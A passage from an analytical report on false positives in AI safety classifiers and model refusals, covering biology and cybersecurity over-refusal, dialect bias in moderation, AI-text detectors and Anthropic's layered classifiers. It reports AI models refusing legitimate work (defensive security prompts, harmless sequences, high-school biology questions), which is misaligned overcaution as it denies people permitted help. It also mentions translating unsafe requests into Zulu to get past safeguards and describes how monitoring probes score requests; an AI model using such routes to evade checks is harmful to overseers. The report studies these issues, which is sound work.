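Most of *BioTIER*'s harmless prompts ask for knowledge, while the protein prompts ask for a detailed design procedure. The tests also differ in how they access the models and what they count as a refusal. Whatever the reason for the different results, it would be badly misleading to summarize them as either "GPT-5.5 refuses 58% of harmless biology" or "GPT-5.5 almost never refuses harmless biology".

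A model can refuse more dangerous requests while still answering about as many harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice within weeks, the share of dangerous prompts it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

Protective work can trigger refusals too. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, half harmless and half stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 declined 18, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 examined them all. A false-positive rate calculated only from the sequences a model agreed to screen would omit these refusals.

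In chemistry, an older test that Weidener and colleagues summarize found similarly large differences between companies' models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

### Computer security

People who defend computers use the same words as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the prompts while under attack, so nobody had selected them to be difficult, and all had a legitimate purpose.

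Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. These rates imply that about 5% of the prompts contained such words, and that those prompts accounted for about one in eight refusals. A list of banned words therefore can't explain most of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues likewise found that a prompt's overall meaning, as represented by a language model, predicted refusals much better than particular words did.

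Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students claimed authorization by mentioning the competition or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. The explanation itself probably caused some of these refusals, because the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote the prompts without it. Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded bad, which could account for some of the gap. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect when prompts about criminal law invoked legal authority. Models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. An honest hobbyist who explains that they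 collect old locks could then be refused more often than one who gives no reason.

More recent evidence comes from *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well language models can simulate environments in text. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of the items and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.4%, while their predecessors, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused 80.2% and 64.0%. More than 99% of these refusals came with a notice about prohibited cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code, but 11 of 334 about games. Because the researchers weren't trying to trigger a security classifier, the result is a useful check on tests designed to do so, though the simulation tasks are also unlike what programmers typically ask.

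Developers can reduce false positives by training a classifier on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble misuse, but the improvement may not carry over to other harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector that wrongly flagged 48% of a set of harmless prompts containing security vocabulary. After its developers added 419 similar prompts to the training data, the rate fell to 0.1%. But most of the false positives remained on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, which were closer to real security work. The detector had apparently learned what the first set of prompts looked like, so reporting only the fall from 48% to 0.1% would overstate the improvement.

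### Detectors for hijacked agents

Hard negatives also explain part of the poor precision in Abbasi and colleagues' October 2026 study of detectors for hijacked AI agents. The detector whose flags were right only 7.6% of the time at a 2% attack rate had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, not far from a perfect 1. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks but flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records and 38.7% of hard negatives.

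That precision, about 12 false alerts for every correct one, assumes that hard negatives make up 27% of the harmless records, as they did in the test. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual but harmless work could get more false alerts for each correct one, even with the same detector and the same number of attacks.

Artificial test data can make a classifier look much better than it is, as well as much worse. Another detector, which read the full text of each record, reached an area of 0.999 and flagged none of the harmless records in the test. But the generator that produced the records used different templates for different kinds of record. For instance, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training records and in only 5% of the attacked ones. On records from a second benchmark, the detector's area was 0.520, barely better than chance.

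### Balanced test sets and real traffic

A direct way to find out how a classifier treats ordinary users is to run it on a random sample of what they write. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, did this with 3,000 prompts from Polish users of AI assistants. They compared their own classifier, Bielik Guard, with several others, and people then checked every prompt that any of the classifiers had flagged. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, later ran three of the same systems on public test sets with far more harmful text, and the ranking almost reversed:

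| | Bielik Guard | HerBERT-PL-Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of categories | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| **3,000 random user prompts** | | | |
| Flags | 85 | 206 | 581 |
| Correct flags | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| Precision | 77.7% | 31.6% | 11.4% |
| False-positive rate | 0.6% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| **Test set with 43.7% harmful prompts** | | | |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.475 | 0.816 | 0.766 |
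| False-positive rate | 19.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| **520 harmful prompts** | | | |
| Recall | 67.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The published percentages imply that the three systems made almost the same number of correct flags on user prompts, so the difference in precision comes almost entirely from the false ones. The correct flags may have been on different prompts, because the category lists differ and the reviewers judged each system by its own list. A prompt about a topic that only one list covers could be a correct flag for that system and a false one for another. The study also doesn't show how much each system missed, because nobody checked the prompts that no system had flagged.

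Górski and colleagues attribute the reversal to the share of harmful prompts, and argue that both sets of results can be right for the traffic they describe. The arithmetic supports much of this. Their figures for HerBERT-PL-Guard imply a precision of about 89% on the test set, where 43.7% of prompts were harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to about 19% if 2.2% of prompts were harmful, roughly the share of user prompts that each system correctly flagged.

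The base rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't affect the false-positive rate. Bielik Guard's false-positive rate was about 30 times as high on the test set as on user prompts, while Qwen3Guard's was half as high. The harmless prompts in the test set were probably harder to classify, but the settings also differed. Górski and colleagues used new thresholds for Bielik Guard and counted Qwen3Guard's middle grade, "controversial", as safe. On another test set, counting that grade as a flag raised Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. HerBERT-PL-Guard also had an advantage, since its training data included Polish translations of material from the project behind the first test set.

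Random samples have the opposite weakness to hard negatives, because they contain few unusual requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of those refusals may have been justified. Beam had the lowest rate of the three, although it answered fewer harmless requests than other models in a separate test on safety-related subjects. Someone who asks mostly about poisons might therefore find Beam stricter than its competitors, though someone who asks mostly about recipes and homework probably would not.

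## Tests of classifiers that react to style, dialect or language

A classifier can give very different scores to two people who say the same thing because one of them writes in a dialect or a second language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a Jigsaw tool that scores comments for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In African American English the second sentence means the same as the first, and speakers don't take it as an insult.

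Style can affect a classifier's score in several ways. The people who label training examples may misread a dialect as hostile. A word for a group of people may appear mostly in abusive examples, so the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Some detectors also measure how predictable the wording is, which varies between writers for innocent reasons.

### Identity words and dialect

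The early evidence comes from hate-speech detection. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and found that it gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so it helped the classifier predict toxicity in training. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of those containing the word were toxic.

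Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by putting different identity words into the same sentence templates, which gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that used the identity words overrepresented in toxic comments. The area under the ROC curve on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

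Dialect is harder to fix this way because the labels themselves may be wrong. Sap and colleagues examined two large sets of labeled tweets, using a statistical model to estimate from a tweet's words whether it was in African American English. Tweets in the dialect were more likely to carry the label "offensive" in one set and "abusive" in the other. Classifiers trained on the two sets then made these errors:

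| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-offensive tweets labeled offensive (first set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets labeled abusive (second set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first set consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a list of hate speech, and annotators labeled 77% of them offensive, so 46.3% isn't the rate on ordinary tweets. The table may also understate the problem, because a friendly tweet that an annotator wrongly marked as offensive counts as a correct flag if the classifier flagged it too.

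Sap and colleagues also tested annotators by showing 1,351 tweets to online workers, with five rating each tweet under each set of instructions. Without any hint about dialect, workers rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. The hints may have helped some workers understand the tweets better and made others want to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can also reinforce annotators' biases. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't establish which labels are right.

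In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's as offensive. Another labeled 17.8% of the first group's tweets and 8.0% of the second's as abusive. The only label applied significantly more often to the second group was one classifier's "racism" label, which it gave to 0.1% of the first group's tweets and 0.3% of the second's.

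These figures are alert rates, since nobody checked which flags were correct. Part of the gap could come from one group using more words that are common in abuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets containing the same word, either a racial slur or a sexist one. In most cases the gap shrank but didn't disappear.

### Rewriting the same message

Two groups of writers can differ in more than style, including what they write about, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style. A matched rewrite does, by changing the style of a message and keeping its content. In an invented example, a classifier flags 30 of 1,000 harmless messages, then 50 when the same messages are rewritten in a dialect. The rewriting has raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 5%. If the rewrites preserve the meaning, topic can't explain the rise.

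Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used this method on filters for image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, about half of them harmless, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects, which gave 23,080 rewrites. The results for three filters were very different:

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, false positives | LatentGuard, false positives | OpenAI Moderation API, false positives | OpenAI Moderation API, recall |
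|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the original versions, but flagged those in Jamaican English only half as often. OpenAI's filter did not flag harmless prompts more often in any dialect than in the originals. However, it caught somewhat less of the harmful content in most dialects, so their speakers may get less protection.

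A filter might do worse on any unfamiliar text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of each prompt had shifted as much as it did for the dialect version. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its response to Chicano or African American English.

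The rewrites may explain some of the effect, though. When GPT-5.4 rewrote a plain description of a boy doing a jump on a skateboard to say he was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. That rewrite adds slang and vagueness as well as dialect. The Chicano English rewrites, which produced the largest effect, had an average similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different harmless prompts from the same category. The Indian English rewrites, which had almost no effect, averaged 0.75. A second model translated all the rewrites back into standard English and their meaning seemed intact, but such a translation can also remove whatever the first model added. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may reproduce stereotypes.

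A filter may need only a little extra training data to handle a known dialect. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter only on standard English, its false-positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, or roughly 40 prompts, the gap was nearly zero. Real dialect would probably require more, because the training and test prompts came from the same model and the same collections.

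### Current moderation models in eleven languages

Newer models still flag many sentences that only look abusive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three recent safety models on a public set of short sentences in eleven languages. The harmless sentences resembled abusive ones, for example by quoting a hateful remark in order to criticize it. The five systems flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless English sentences. The smallest safety model, a version of Qwen3Guard, flagged 52% of sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. In 2021, four older models wrongly flagged between about 60% and 82% of such sentences.

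In English, a larger version of Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one. It flagged 26% of the harmless sentences, compared with 41%, and missed 9% of the hateful sentences without slurs or insults, compared with 15%. In Arabic, it also flagged fewer harmless sentences, but it missed 63% of the hateful ones, compared with 50% for the smaller version.

A low false-positive rate can be misleading, as the results for Hindi in Latin script show. The keyword list flagged none of the harmless sentences because its Hindi words were in a different script, and it missed all the hateful ones for the same reason. Both Qwen3Guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested, so a company that published only false-positive rates would appear to treat Hindi speakers best. Yet both models missed more than 70% of the hateful Hindi sentences.

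The evidence that some languages get more false flags than others is weaker. Sabadin and colleagues emphasize Arabic, where the third safety model, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of harmless sentences, its highest rate in any language. But they calculated that the gap between PolyGuard's highest and lowest rates was no larger than chance would produce. Even if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, testing 100 sentences in each would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. The safety models were built to judge requests to AI assistants, so classifying hate-speech sentences is somewhat outside their intended use. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that sells detection systems.

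Speakers of the same language can also differ on what is abusive. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *From Languages to Geographies* that English hate-speech data heavily overrepresents authors from the US and the UK. One short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK, so a classifier trained on British tweets could easily flag a Pakistani user for using it.

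### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

Detectors of AI-written text are relevant here because they infer something hidden about a writer from style alone, and a wrong inference can lead to an accusation. They are used to catch misconduct, such as cheating on an essay, rather than dangerous misuse, and the base rate can be much higher because many people use AI to write.

Many of these detectors rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text. AI-written text tends to be predictable, so the detectors are more likely to flag text with low perplexity. But someone writing in a second language may use common words and simple sentences, which also lower perplexity.

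Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL English test essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The average false-positive rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

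The two groups differed in age and assignment as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also tested rewritten versions of the same essays. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average flag rate fell to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The second result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had written part of those essays, so some of the flags were arguably correct. The first is more convincing because the flag rate fell even though ChatGPT had edited the essays.

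*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The detectors with the highest rates flagged practically everything, edited or not, so their results are of little use for judging the effect of style. Among the others, editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so whether the same corrections make false alarms more or less likely can depend on the detector. The data came from an editing company where one of the researchers works. It includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't be used to measure the gap in false-positive rates between native and non-native writers.

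That gap may depend on the language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of detector. The simplest of the three wrongly flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by non-native writers and 6.2% of 450 by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance. Czech learners' grammar mistakes made their essays less predictable than native ones, despite their small vocabulary. But the simplest detector also flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. It had been trained mostly on newspapers, magazines and books, and academic style caused far more false alarms than non-native style.

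Newer commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained almost no AI text. Pangram 4 flagged two of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. Neither paper's result gives a separate false-positive rate for second-language writers.

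The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low rates for both commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted low-confidence results. A university that treats such results as proof of cheating would therefore accuse many more innocent applicants than the lower rate suggests.

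### A commercial safety API in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

In October 2026, Tuzhykov (*SITO*, 2026) tested Tuteliq's commercial system, which screens messages on platforms with young users for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The test had 2,332 invented cases, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless. Most of the harmless ones were hard negatives, such as a bank's genuine warning about scams. Some cases were in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that many people speak but few datasets include.

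| Language | Cases | Recall | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% (0.7–2.4%) |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% (2.1–8.7%) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% (0.1–4.6%) |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% (0.0–7.6%) |
| Switching between Ukrainian and Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0.0% (0.0–8.4%) |
| Switching between Ukrainian and English | 85 | 100.0% | 2.3% (0.4–12.1%) |
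| Ukrainian in Latin script | 83 | 97.6% | 0.0% (0.0–8.6%) |

The results show no penalty for Surzhyk, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest one. The higher rate for original Ukrainian comes from seven false positives, all on harmless messages made by removing the harmful parts from harmful messages. Some of them may have kept a suspicious element by mistake.

Tuzhykov also calculated cautious lower estimates of precision for the six English categories, using the low end of the plausible range for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate:

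| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision, worst category | Precision, best category |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 49.9% | 73.4% |

With the average English rates instead, precision is about 41% when 1% of messages are harmful, and about 0.7% when 1 in 10,000 are, as in the earlier examples.

Language models wrote all the cases, and the model that wrote them may have mattered more than the language. Recall was 93.6% on cases from Claude but 67.9% on those from Qwen, a model that Tuzhykov had held back as a check. The system flagged 0.7% of the harmless cases from Claude and two of the 26 from Qwen. The Qwen sample is tiny, but it suggests that results on machine-written Surzhyk may not hold for Surzhyk written by people. A company that Tuteliq had engaged paid for the study. Tuteliq could correct factual errors but had no editorial control.

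### When style is real evidence

Some unusual writing does signal misuse. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. This gives attackers a reason to write in Zulu, so a company worried about biological weapons might look harder at Zulu requests. But almost everyone who writes in Zulu does so because they speak it. Translating requests and classifying their content would address the attack directly, without treating the language itself as suspicious.

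Raising a classifier's threshold for a dialect reduces false alarms, but the classifier then misses more of the abuse that speakers receive in that dialect. Better training examples can reduce both errors.

None of the tests above separately measures false positives on role-play, fiction, archaic or coded language, or the writing of neurodivergent people. The mechanisms suggest some risks, since a villain's threat in a novel can contain the same words as a real one, and a player's private slang can look like an attempt to get past a filter. Matched rewrites could test these styles, but asking a model to write "like an autistic person" would mostly test the model's stereotypes. It would be better to collect pairs that people wrote themselves, such as the first draft of a message and the version they sent after someone told them it sounded odd.

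## Biology and chemistry classifiers on deployed AI assistants

Anthropic has published several figures for how often its biology and chemistry classifiers block people from using its assistant, Claude. The figures fell from about 44% of traffic for an early prototype to 0.05% for a system the company tried in December 2025. Six months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology, because it thought the new model could help far more dangerous users than its older models.

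### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the blocked list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each rule, and software produced more by translating and rewording these. The developers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier scores the text as Claude writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

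When the researchers left out the examples based on the allowed list, the classifiers caught far fewer attempts at misuse. This is probably because a classifier that is poor at recognizing harmless chemistry gives high scores to harmless questions, so the developers have to raise the threshold to limit false positives, and more misuse gets through. Sharma and colleagues also found that they could reduce false positives by noting which harmless subjects an earlier version refused and adding them to the list. That helps with subjects that developers notice, which may not include many rare hobbies.

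The request classifier's instructions require it to flag any conversation in which someone tries to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the topic, because a code could hide a dangerous request. When hobbyists teach Claude languages they invented for fun, their conversations are therefore false positives by design, at least under the harm-based definition.

### What the 0.38% figure measured

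The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, because the researchers had put resistance to misuse ahead of everything else. An improved version that still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. The best-known figure, 0.38%, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons.

The researchers compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. It is unlikely to be zero, because a filter running on top of a model can add refusals but can't remove any, although *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the same work, describes the increase as not statistically significant.

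The low figure also partly reflects a target. The researchers chose thresholds that added no more than 0.5 points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. Results on chemistry were worse:

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---:|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4% |
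| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The first two rows count only refusals that the classifiers added to Claude's own. People asking about chemistry were about nine times as likely to be refused by the classifiers as the average user, although the two samples come from different sources. The gap between the exam sets is even larger, so a chemist with a hard question would probably be refused much more often than a student doing homework. Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging complex technical material may take more understanding than the classifier has. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of misuse, which supports that explanation.

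### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that runs a light check on everything and a second check on whatever seems suspicious. The first check is a *probe*. For each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude reads or writes, it computes a large set of numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to produce a harm score. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

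Two features of the training reduce false alarms. The developers average the score over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is unlikely to trigger a flag. They also penalize the probe especially heavily for confidently classifying harmless text as harmful.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

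final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system stops the answer only if the final score is too high. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a question to a manager where the older system might have refused. The probe looks for attempts to get harmful material, while the topic filter that OpenAI uses as a first stage only checks whether the subject is biology.

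Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the stronger classifier cleared about 99% of the queries it received. At those rates, 10 million queries would lead to about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flags.

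It is harder to tell whether the two stages make the same mistakes. The stronger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with another text classifier's, which suggests that the probe uses different evidence. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attempts to get around the safeguards, so the result may not hold for harmless chemistry. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, even with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Two classifiers with the same overall refusal rate could therefore differ in how often they wrongly refuse scientists.

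The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change between them as an 87% drop in refusals. The older figure counts extra refusals per conversation from a chemical weapons classifier, and the newer one counts flags per query from a system with a different scope. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the new system with a version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. An intermediate design without the probe refused 0.036%. The new system's clearer advantages were that it needed about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system, and that it resisted attacks better.

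### What 0.05% implies about precision

The blog post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted all queries, so the figure is an alert rate. Dividing an assumed base rate by it gives the highest possible precision:

| Assumed base rate | Correct flags, at most, out of 5,000 | Highest possible precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
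| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2,500 | 50% |

If 1 query in 100,000 were misuse, at least 98% of the flags would be wrong. That base rate is only an assumption. For half of the flags to be right, at least 1 query in 4,000 would have to be an attempt to get help with weapons of mass destruction, which seems high for a service that people use mostly for other things. But one determined person can send hundreds of queries, so the share of queries that are misuse could be much higher than the share of users who attempt it.

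By the earlier calculation, even a precision of 2% can justify blocking when a miss could lead to thousands of deaths. The burden on an average user would also be light, with about one flag every 100 days for someone who sends 20 queries a day. A hobby chemist who sends as many would get one about every 11 days if chemistry queries were still about nine times as likely to trigger the classifiers.

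### Blocking biology on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model automatically redirected certain requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to Opus 4.8, which wasn't capable enough to complete the high-risk ones. As AiNews' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* also reports, Anthropic expected these fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, the alert rate discussed earlier.

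Five percent is 100 times 0.05%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A session can contain many queries, and the 5% covers all four subjects, so biology's share could be much smaller. The consequence was also milder because most users would get an answer from Opus 4.8 where the older system would have refused.

Most of the increase probably reflects a change in whom Anthropic was trying to stop. In September 2026, the company said that older models such as Sonnet 4.5, the source of the 0.05% figure, were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, for the Associated Press, that the older models' safeguards aimed mostly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons. Fable 5, however, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated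 that it could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

A classifier meant to stop novices can ignore most research requests, but one meant to stop experts has to examine requests that look like ordinary research, and most people who send those are scientists. Anthropic dealt with this by adding the wide safety margin described earlier.

A diagram in Anthropic's August post shows requests arranged from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with a boundary beyond which the classifier blocks everything. With a perfect classifier, the boundary could sit exactly where dual-use work begins. At launch, Anthropic set it so far toward the harmless end that the classifier allowed little of biology.

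The company's other reason was that the block let everyone else use the model sooner. That reason is strong if the alternative was to delay the release. The block interrupted biologists and wasted some of their money, but a delay would have left them with an older model. The argument is weaker if Anthropic could have built a finer classifier before launch, and outsiders have no good way to judge that.

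They also have limited means of checking how dangerous the model is. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, objects that the company relied largely on subjective evidence to judge chemical and biological risk. It adds that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that risk, although the company gave outside reviewers access to a near-final version of the model for several other risks. Anthropic can justify more false positives when it estimates greater harm from a miss, so this estimate affects scientists who have never misused anything.

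Anthropic had also promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that the model would send questions in those fields to an earlier one.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an independent test of how far the block extended. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight MMLU subjects and asked for only the letter of the right answer. The model's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so neither the questions nor the test software alone explains the blocks.

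| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about which senses detect chemicals. A third was about how many phases of a three-component mixture can be in equilibrium, which has little to do with biology.

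The intervals are wide because each subject had only 15 questions. The data can't establish whether the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology, though the tester emphasizes that it did so in this test. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 10% of the time. The data do show that the classifier blocked most high-school biology questions of this kind, and far more often than questions in unrelated subjects.

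Even these intervals may be too narrow, since they are calculated for a random sample, and the first 15 questions in a file could share a source or a topic. Few people ask an assistant to answer with a single letter, and the safeguards might respond differently to a student who explains what they are studying. The tester also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model.

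The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics it would be 57%, and with more subjects like these it would be lower. The 36% rate is consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. A biology teacher could trigger the safeguards every day without noticeably changing Anthropic's figure.

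Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so most of these results confirm that the classifier worked as intended. Blocked virology questions might not count as false positives by Anthropic's definition, but all 43 do by the harm-based definition, because an answer to a published exam question gives a poisoner or weapon-maker nothing new.

The consequence was also harsher than a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each of the tester's blocked questions ended in an error message about an apparent usage policy violation. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. A biologist running an overnight analysis could lose much more from that error than from a weaker answer.

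### The August rewrite

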